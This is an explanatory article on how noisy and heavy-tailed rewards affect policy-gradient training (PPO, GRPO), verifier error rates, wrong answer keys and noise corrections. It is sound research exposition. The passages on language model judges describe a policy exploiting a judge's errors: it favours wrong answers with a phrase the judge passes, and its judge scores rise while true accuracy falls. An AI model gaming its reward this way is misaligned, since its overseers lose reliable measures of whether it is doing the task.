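# Noisy and heavy-tailed learning signals: why training oscillates, collapses or yields brittle policies, and what stabilises it

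## How a policy learns from rewards, and what noisy and heavy-tailed mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The actions are motor commands for a walking robot, and tokens, the words and word fragments that make up an answer, for a language model.

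Rewards can come from a game's score, a model fitted to human judgements, or a program that checks the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the checking program is usually called a verifier, and it can be a unit test or an answer matcher. Any of these sources can be wrong. A verifier can pass a wrong answer or fail a right one, and a model fitted to human judgements can give an absurdly high score to nonsense. The training procedure uses only the score, whether or not it is correct. How much the errors matter depends on their size, their frequency and whether they favour one behaviour over another.

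### One training step

Training repeats a loop that starts with sampling. The policy acts in its environment or answers a batch of prompts, in a run called a rollout, and the trainer records each action and its probability. The reward source scores what happened, and the trainer turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better an action or answer scored than the policy's average in the same situation. A reward of 0.7 gives an advantage of 0.5 if the policy averages 0.2, but −0.2 if it averages 0.9.

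From the advantages the trainer computes the policy gradient, the estimated direction of parameter change that raises expected reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimator. Written out for a batch of $N$ sampled actions, it is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

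Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\hat A_t$ for the estimated advantage. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled action more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The loop ends with the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \hat g$, where $\alpha$ is a small number called the learning rate. The trainer then samples a fresh batch from the changed policy.

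The logarithm makes up for how seldom a rare action appears in the batch. The gradient of $\log \pi$ equals the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so each appearance of a rare action counts for more.

The gradient estimate is noisy even when the rewards are perfectly accurate. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains why for REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm. Its estimate is right on average, but each sampled score depends on all later actions and rewards, which vary a lot between runs. Subtracting the policy's average score reduces this variance without changing the expected gradient, which is the main reason for using advantages.

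Someone has to supply that average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, usually relies on a second network that learns to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped the second network. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a score. The replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

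$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With one reward per answer, every token in answer $i$ gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$.

In a group of eight answers, two right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If $q$ is the fraction of right answers, as in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), right answers get $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and wrong answers get $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing; implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on the group's size and on the convention for the standard deviation.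 Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance changes the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54.

Suppose the policy that produced this group can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. It gives the right one with probability 0.25, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the right answer. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. Averaging over the group gives (2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8, or about 0.43. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 25.8%.

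If the verifier mistakenly passes one of the six wrong answers, three answers have reward 1. The advantages become +1.29 for those three and −0.77 for the rest, so the misgraded answer now has a positive advantage instead of a negative one. The gradient falls to 0.32, which makes the step about a quarter smaller, but the step still points in the right direction.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

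Sampling is expensive, so trainers like to use one batch for several updates. After the first of them the batch is out of date, because it came from a policy that no longer exists. The remedy is to weight each advantage by the importance ratio, the probability of the sampled action under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

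*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the purpose plainly: the weighting approximates the update that samples from the current policy would have produced. On its own it puts no brake on the movement, and Schulman and colleagues warn that maximising the weighted objective without a constraint leads to excessively large updates. PPO therefore clips the ratio:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

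Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, an action's contribution to the objective stops growing once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. Changes in the wrong direction still count in full, because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a technical text, states that clipping limits the incentive to move but leaves the ratio itself unbounded. A probability can therefore change by more than a fifth. In the two-answer policy, once the right answer passes 30%, its ratio exceeds 1.2 and the two right samples stop contributing to the gradient. The wrong answer, at 70% instead of 75%, has a ratio of 0.93, which is still above the lower limit of 0.8, so the six wrong samples keep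 pushing its probability down and the right answer's up. The gradient vanishes only when the wrong answer reaches 60%, which puts the right answer at 40%, a ratio of 1.6.

GRPO uses the same clipped form, but *DeepSeekMath*'s training run made only one update per batch. The ratio is then exactly one when the trainer computes the gradient, and clipping has no effect, as long as the sampling and training software agree on the probabilities.

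Two further terms often join the objective. The KL penalty is a cost on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more; between a 40/60 policy and a 25/75 reference it is 0.054. It is multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04, to give the penalty. Clipping discourages moving far from the policy that produced the latest batch, while the KL penalty discourages drift over the whole run. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the usual rationale for the penalty, which is that a learned reward is most trustworthy on behaviour similar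 to what it was fitted to, so the policy should stay close to that behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the penalty in GRPO. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it, as does *AgentMath* (2025), whose stated reason is to make exploration easier.

Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. The 25/75 policy has an entropy of 0.56, and a 99/1 policy has an entropy of 0.06. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the entropy to the objective so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Without some spread, learning stops because answers the policy never produces are never scored.

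### Random, systematic and rare extreme errors

The recorded reward is the true reward plus an error. Three kinds of error need separate treatment because more data helps with some much more than others.

Random error averages zero for every answer and has a moderate spread. For example, a human rater may be sometimes a little generous and sometimes a little harsh. By the law of large numbers, the mean of many independent errors approaches zero. If single errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ independent errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as much data reduces the typical error to a tenth. A trainer with enough time and computing power can therefore make random error very small by using more data.

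Systematic error has a nonzero average, so averaging over more samples does not remove it. If the error is the same for every answer, it does no harm. When a grader adds 0.3 to every reward, for example, the group mean also rises by 0.3 and the advantages do not change. The error is harmful when it depends on what the policy did, as when a verifier passes any answer that ends in a neatly formatted box, regardless of what is in the box. More samples then make the estimated update more precise but do not correct its direction.

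Rare, extreme errors are hard to average out. Their mean may well be zero, but a few enormous values make up so much of the total that the errors cancel only over far more data than any batch contains. Later batches may not repair the damage, because one bad batch changes the policy's parameters and all later samples come from the changed policy.

### Two meanings of heavy-tailed

Distributions that produce such values go by the name heavy-tailed, a term with two formal definitions in common use. The narrower one asks for a power law: for large $t$,

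$$P(X > t) \sim C\,t^{-a}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Moments of order $a$ and above are infinite. The variance is therefore infinite when $a$ is 2 or less, and at 1 or less even the mean fails to be finite.

The wider definition asks only that the tail be heavier than that of every exponential distribution:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{\lambda t}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for all } \lambda > 0$$

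Kwa and colleagues use the wider definition. Every power law satisfies it, because an exponential outgrows any power of $t$, but so do other distributions, such as that of a variable that exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. This variable exceeds 100 about once in 22,000 draws, compared with once in 1,000 for a power law with index 1.5 that starts at 1, and about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup> for an exponential distribution with mean 1. It is heavy-tailed under the wider definition but not the narrower one. All its moments are finite, so the $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ rule still holds, though it may take a large sample before the rule is useful. A result about infinite variance therefore need not apply to everything that satisfies the wider definition.

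The rule doesn't apply to a power law with an index between 1 and 2, because $\sigma$ is infinite. At an index of 1.5, the typical error of the mean shrinks with the cube root of $n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as much data instead of a hundred times.

The table compares the largest draw in batches of 100 from the power law just mentioned (minimum 1, index 1.5), which has a true mean of 3, and from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both 3. For each distribution, a row gives the size that the largest draw exceeds in the stated share of batches and, in brackets, how much a draw of that size adds to the batch mean.

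| Share of batches | Largest draw, power law | Largest draw, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 28 (0.28) | 10 (0.10) |
| 1 in 10 | 97 (0.97) | 12 (0.12) |
| 1 in 100 | 463 (4.6) | 14 (0.14) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,150 (21.5) | 16 (0.16) |

With the power law, one batch in a hundred contains a single draw larger than the usual total of the other 99. In one batch in a thousand, the largest draw pushes the batch mean above seven times the true mean. A training run with several thousand updates will include a few such batches. Under the normal distribution, the largest draw hardly affects the batch mean, however unlucky the batch.

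If two independent heavy-tailed draws have a very large sum, the most likely explanation is that one of them was extreme, as Kwa and colleagues note. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) reports that for light-tailed distributions such as the normal, the two draws tend to contribute about equally to a very large sum.

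A reward with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed under either definition. This includes the 0 or 1 from a verifier and the score from any reward model that reads inputs of limited length, since such a model can produce only finitely many scores. Kwa and colleagues call such a reward effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. A bounded reward can still produce very large gradients, because the gradient multiplies the advantage by the importance ratio and by the gradient of a log-probability, and both can become very large where probabilities are small. The tails of real policy gradients therefore have to be measured.

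### Oscillation, collapse and brittle boundaries

Training oscillates when the policy, or its performance, keeps moving between different states instead of settling. For example, a language model might drift towards long answers over several hundred updates, then back to short ones, then towards long ones again. Its average score over the run can be good even though the quality of the final policy depends on when training happens to stop.

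Collapse is a sudden and usually lasting fall in performance during training. It tends to last because the policy generates its own training data, so once most of its answers are bad, the next batch contains few good ones for the gradient to reinforce.

Oscillation and collapse both show up on a chart of performance over time. A brittle boundary is a dividing line between two behaviours, where a very small change in reward, parameters or input can switch the policy from one to the other. It may not show up on the chart, because a finished policy can have such a boundary and still score well.

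A policy can be brittle to small changes in its rewards, its parameters or its inputs. If an answer with a caveat earns 0.80 and the same answer without it earns 0.79, a policy that maximises reward always includes the caveat. If the first score drops by 0.02, which is well within the error of most graders, the best policy never includes it. A small change in parameters might be one more update, or the rounding when engineers store a network at lower numerical precision. A small change in inputs might be a rewording that keeps a question's meaning but turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to the others. For example, a policy can give the same answer under every rewording anyone tries, yet have learned that answer only because its reward was 0.01 higher.

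## When wrong rewards slow learning and when they reverse it

A verifier that grades every answer 1 or 0 can be off by at most 1, while a learned reward model can be off by far more. How the verifier's errors affect training depends on how often they occur and whether it repeats the same ones.

Let FP be the probability that the verifier passes a wrong answer (a false positive), and FN the probability that it fails a right one (a false negative). A right answer then passes with probability 1 − FN. The difference between the two pass rates is

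$$J = (1-\mathrm{FN}) - \mathrm{FP} = 1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN}$$

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

### From error rates to the speed of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how GRPO behaves on average with such a verifier. In the simplest case, there is one right and one wrong answer, and the policy gives the wrong one with probability $p$.

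GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both answers' rewards, so the mean drops out of the difference between their expected advantages, and only the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = (1-\mathrm{FN}) - Jp$$

Here $q$ is the overall pass rate. The policy's only parameter is $z$, the log-odds of the wrong answer. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for the wrong answer and $-p$ for the right one. Weighting each by the answer's frequency and expected advantage gives the average push on $z$:

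$$p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-p)\,p\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{right}] = -\,p(1-p)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With a learning rate $\eta$ and many small steps, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines which way $p$ moves on average. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If $J$ is zero, $p$ has no average direction and changes only through random sampling. If $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1, and more training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues call the change at zero a phase transition. Verifiers with $J$ of 0.05 and −0.05 are almost equally uninformative, but the first moves $p$ towards 0 and the second moves it towards 1.

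If $p$ is exactly 1, it stays at 1 however good the verifier is, because the batch never contains a right answer to reinforce. With several different right and wrong answers, the equation gains another positive factor, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. This extension still assumes the verifier passes every wrong answer with the same probability.

If FP = 0.2, FN = 0.3 and $p$ = 0.5, then $J$ is 0.5, the pass rate is 0.45 and $\sigma$ is 0.497, so $p$ falls at a rate of $0.063\eta$. With a perfect verifier, $J$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, so $p$ falls at $0.125\eta$, about twice as fast.

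Rad and colleagues conclude that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but their equation gives a factor of two only near $p$ = 0.5. The slowdown grows as the policy improves, because a perfect verifier then gives almost every answer a 1, so $\sigma$ shrinks and dividing by it amplifies the few remaining differences in reward. The noisy verifier still rejects 30% of the right answers, which keeps its $\sigma$ near 0.46. Integrating the equation shows that training with the noisy verifier takes about three times as long as with a perfect one to bring $p$ from 50% down to 5%, and about five times as long to bring it down to 1%. In the long run, $p$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ with false negatives and to $1/t^2$ without them.

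### Code generation with random verifier errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and they flipped each answer's unit-test verdict at random. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved at the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

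| $J$ | FP | FN | Solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ correctly predicts the direction of every change, but the equation predicts the speeds less well. It gives a slower drift at $J$ = −0.1 than at 0.3, yet at −0.1 the model lost nearly everything it could do. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy writes longer answers, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. These extra false negatives would lower $J$ further.

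According to the paper, noise with a positive $J$ changes the speed of learning but not the final result. These runs cannot confirm that the final result is the same, because the noisy runs were still behind the clean one after 1,410 updates.

The two rows at $J$ = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their long-run formulas, but those formulas predict the opposite, with the faster decline when there are no false negatives. The runs were also far from the long-run regime. At the starting accuracy, $p$ is about 0.87, and $J/\sigma$ is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only, so the equation favours the false-negative verifier early in training, when most answers are wrong. Groups of eight narrow this advantage, because with that verifier nearly three quarters of them would contain no passed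 answer.

A KL penalty also changes the end point. Rad and colleagues show that $p$ then settles where the pull towards the reference policy balances the push from the rewards. When $J$ is negative, this point lies between the reference policy's error rate and 1, so the penalty prevents total collapse, but the trained policy still has a higher error rate than the reference policy.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a fixed penalty, noise always lowers the policy's final accuracy, even when $J$ is positive. How much it does so depends on the penalty coefficient $\beta$. In their model, if $\beta$ is 0.5, a reference policy that is right 25% of the time reaches only 71% with the noisy verifier of the example above, but close to 100% with a perfect verifier. If $\beta$ is 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the policy ends above 99.9% with either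 verifier.

### Errors that hit a whole group at once

So far, each answer has had an independent chance of a wrong grade. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which grades go wrong together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, and used another 90 for validation. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. An answer without a properly marked code block got −0.25, and they added no noise to this penalty.

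In all four noise structures, each test result has the same chance of being wrong. The table shows the average validation reward at the same late checkpoint, with a 10% flip rate. Most of the results with noise come from only one or two runs.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
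| All tests of one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Plesner and colleagues then raised the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per setting. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward stayed within 1 point (0.01) of the clean value of 0.890 at every rate they tried up to 20%. It fell by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%. The decline was clear at higher rates, where the best checkpoints averaged 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%, compared with 0.900 with clean rewards. At the lower rates, the uncertainty is larger than the differences. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a 2.9-point drop to a 1.8-point gain, and it covers only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems.

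The tolerance for whole-group flips follows from the way GRPO computes advantages. Suppose each reward $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$. The group mean becomes one minus the old mean, so each answer's distance from the mean keeps its size and changes its sign. The standard deviation does not change. The whole list of advantages $\mathbf{A}$ therefore becomes $-\mathbf{A}$. If this happens with probability $f$, the expected advantages are

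$$(1-f)\,\mathbf{A} + f\,(-\mathbf{A}) = (1-2f)\,\mathbf{A}$$

At a flip rate of 20%, 60% of the clean signal remains on average, because one group in five pushes the policy in the wrong direction at full strength. Plesner and colleagues sampled 48 prompts at a time, so about ten groups pushed the wrong way and 38 the right way. At 40%, only a fifth of the signal remains, and at 50% none does. This calculation omits the format penalty, and clipping can change how the signal scales with the flip rate.

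Flipping each answer's reward independently gives the same expected reward as flipping the whole group, $f + (1-2f)r_i$, but GRPO normalises each noisy group separately. Plesner and colleagues point out that independent flips can reorder the answers within a group, whereas whole-group noise either preserves or reverses their order. In the earlier group of eight with two right answers, the two kinds of noise differ little on average. The expected gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 2.31 with clean rewards, 1.85 with 10% whole-group flips and 1.80 with 10% per-answer flips.

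The difference is larger in groups whose answers are all right. Clean rewards and whole-group flips produce no gradient there, because every answer gets the same reward. These runs use groups of 16, so if the verifier wrongly fails one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26 each. With per-answer flips at 10%, about four in five such groups contain at least one wrongly failed answer. The resulting gradients average zero over many groups, but they add random error to the updates, and they become more common as the policy solves more problems. This probably explains some of the 2 to 3 points that Qwen3 8B loses under per-answer flips, though with so few runs, the loss could also be due to chance.

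At 50% flips, $J$ is zero, but the model improved from 0.487 before training to an average best of 0.599. It could improve because the format penalty still rewarded it for producing a block of code, even though the test results carried no information about whether the code worked.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct answers, but a larger share of the answers the smaller judge passed were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run.

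A judge's errors differ from coin flips because they depend on the content of the answer, which the policy can change. Suppose right answers pass 70% of the time and wrong answers pass 5% of the time, except for a tenth of wrong answers, which contain a phrase that raises their pass rate to 95%. The average FP is then 0.14 and $J$ is 0.56. But the policy that maximises the recorded reward always gives a wrong answer containing the phrase, because such answers pass more often than right ones. As these answers become more common, FP rises and $J$ eventually falls below zero. Measuring $J$ only at the start of training would not reveal this.

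### Wrong answer keys and the dispute over spurious rewards

A verifier can work perfectly and still give the wrong reward if the answer key is wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that this might hardly matter. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), Shao's group trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly 100% wrong, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it came within 5% of the accuracy of the same model trained on correct keys. Shao's group suggested that training had brought out reasoning patterns the model had already learned in pretraining. Lv and colleagues (2025) also found large gains with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random.

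Zhu and Kang examined the keys, which were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that an automatic check had marked as wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the check had not recognised a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared the keys with these lists using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

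Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on what remained scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, 10.0% lower on the AIME competition problems and 8.5% lower on the AMC problems. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth of the keys were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. Using random numbers as keys lowered accuracy further, to below the model's starting level.

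With a single attempt at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys still did slightly better than the untrained one. It did no better than a model that Zhu and Kang rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Most likely, much of the apparent learning from wrong rewards was learning to present answers properly, as in the runs of Plesner and colleagues with 50% flips.

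Clipping is another proposed explanation, since it might limit the biased gradients that wrong rewards produce. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half of the keys wrong, two of which changed the clipping limits. All five finished 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary GRPO with clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO with the same wrong keys. This is evidence against clipping as a remedy for wrong keys, but it doesn't show how much clipping contributed to the original result.

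The wrong keys in these experiments came from a model's mistakes, so Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL queries (Text2SQL), and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

### Fresh errors and fixed errors

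Plesner and colleagues found little loss with 20% of groups flipped, while Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise. Much of this difference may arise because Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, whereas a wrong answer key is wrong every time. This explanation is an inference, not a result from either paper, but Zhu and Kang object to studies with random flips on the related ground that rule-based verifiers are deterministic.

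Consider one prompt with a fixed wrong key. The verifier fails every right answer, so FN is 1. It passes only the wrong answers that match the key. If these make up a share $k$ of the policy's wrong answers, FP is $k$ and

$$J = 1 - k - 1 = -k$$

For this prompt, $J$ is zero if the policy never gives the answer in the key and negative if it sometimes does. Each pass through the data repeats the same error, so more training cannot average it out. If all the rewards in a group are instead flipped together with 20% probability, drawn anew on each pass, every prompt has a $J$ of 0.6.

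If this is right, fresh flips should do little harm until $J$ approaches zero, and then learning should fail on all prompts at once. Fixed wrong keys should do harm roughly in proportion to their share, because $J$ is still 1 on the prompts with correct keys and the model keeps learning from them. The results show both patterns. Flips caused a loss of about 2 points at 30%, 8 at 40% and 30 at 50%, while the loss from wrong keys grew gradually all the way to 100%.

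Zhu and Kang's training records are also consistent with this. Their wrong keys came from a model's own mistakes, so $k$ should be large. The average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the model repeated its old mistakes more readily than it produced right answers.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the results may conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments used different models and tasks, and the interval for 20% flips is wide enough to include losses like those Zhu and Kang measured at low noise rates. Second, in one experiment a positive $J$ did not protect the policy.

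Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, simulated a checker with an FP of 0.2 and an FN of 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the answer's format. $J$ was therefore positive either way, at 0.75 or 0.35. Yet uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. The simulation always gave the same text the same grade, but long solutions seldom repeat word for word, so most of the errors were in effect fresh. Neither the sign of $J$ nor the difference between fresh and fixed errors explains the decline. To test the effect of that difference directly, researchers could train the same model twice on the same problems with the same error rates, drawing the errors afresh in one run and fixing them in the other.

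### Correcting the reward or the gradient

If the error rates are known, a trainer can try to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two methods, both adapted from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels. The backward correction replaces the recorded reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FP}}{1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}}$$

With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.6 for a pass and −0.4 for a fail. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1. A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, provided both error rates are known. However, dividing by $J$ increases the spread of the rewards. When $J$ is 0.1, passes and fails are 10 points apart.

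The forward correction needs only FN. It multiplies the log-probability gradient of a passed answer by FN and that of a failed answer by FN − 1, here +0.3 and −0.7. Right answers then have an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong answers have 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.5, or $-J$. Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of right ones, so the expected update is $J$ times the clean gradient.

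Cai and colleagues estimate FN during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model that can overturn the rejection. In their tests, errors in this estimate had little effect on the forward correction, but the backward correction performed worse when the trainer overestimated the error rates.

Neither correction works if the trainer applies it to the rewards and then runs GRPO as usual. The backward correction multiplies every reward by one constant and adds another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both, so the advantages don't change. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the corrected values in the GRPO objective without normalising them. El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard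 deviation.

El Mansouri and colleagues needed both FP and FN, so they set aside 20% of the data, changed numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's errors on the resulting set. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this set had 1,494 examples, enough to estimate $J$ to within about 0.11. The method assumes that the reward model catches these artificial mistakes as reliably as it catches the policy's own.

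The measured gains are mostly small:

| Study | Training reward | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, four models, forward correction | Rule-based checker | 15.9–50.8% | 17.3–53.2% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, mathematics, Dr. GRPO | Two reward models | 52.5–72.6% | 59.2–74.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, code, Dr. GRPO | One reward model | 8.6–9.0% | 8.7–10.5% |

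Cai and colleagues reported individual gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points, while El Mansouri and colleagues reported gains of 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and of 0.1 and 1.5 points in code. The gains were far larger in the simulation with format-dependent errors, where the score rose from 17.6% to 31.2% with the backward correction and to 31.9% with the forward correction.

The source of these gains is not obvious. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when the error rates are the same for every answer to a prompt and $J$ is positive, the uncorrected expected gradient for that prompt already points in the right direction, and only its length is wrong. The forward weight is the recorded reward minus the constant 1 − FN, and subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient.

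When Dr. GRPO uses one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction divides every advantage by the same $J$, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better settings rather than from removing noise. In one set of runs with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected training and 65.7% with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the clean runs may just have had poor settings.

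El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO runs also give an idea of how much results vary by chance. With one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction and 79.1% with the full method. By the paper's argument, correcting the rewards and then normalising them in the usual way should change nothing, but a third version that did this reached 72.8%. They take the drop as proof that the adjusted standard deviation is necessary. If the argument is right, the 3.7-point drop from the uncorrected run is due to chance, and it is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the full method.

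Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, one of their five variants, with the true noise rates, but it brought no consistent improvement when half of the keys were wrong. On the uncorrected BIRD examples, models trained with it did 5.1% to 16.3% worse than models trained on clean data. Errors that are fixed for each prompt would explain this failure. A correction with one FN for the whole dataset assumes that $J$ is positive for every prompt and rescales the update by a positive factor. On a prompt with a wrong key, $J$ is zero or negative, so this rescaling cannot make the update point the right way. Repairing the key can correct the update's direction, as it did for the corrected BIRD examples.

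## Rare extreme reward errors and the limits of a KL penalty

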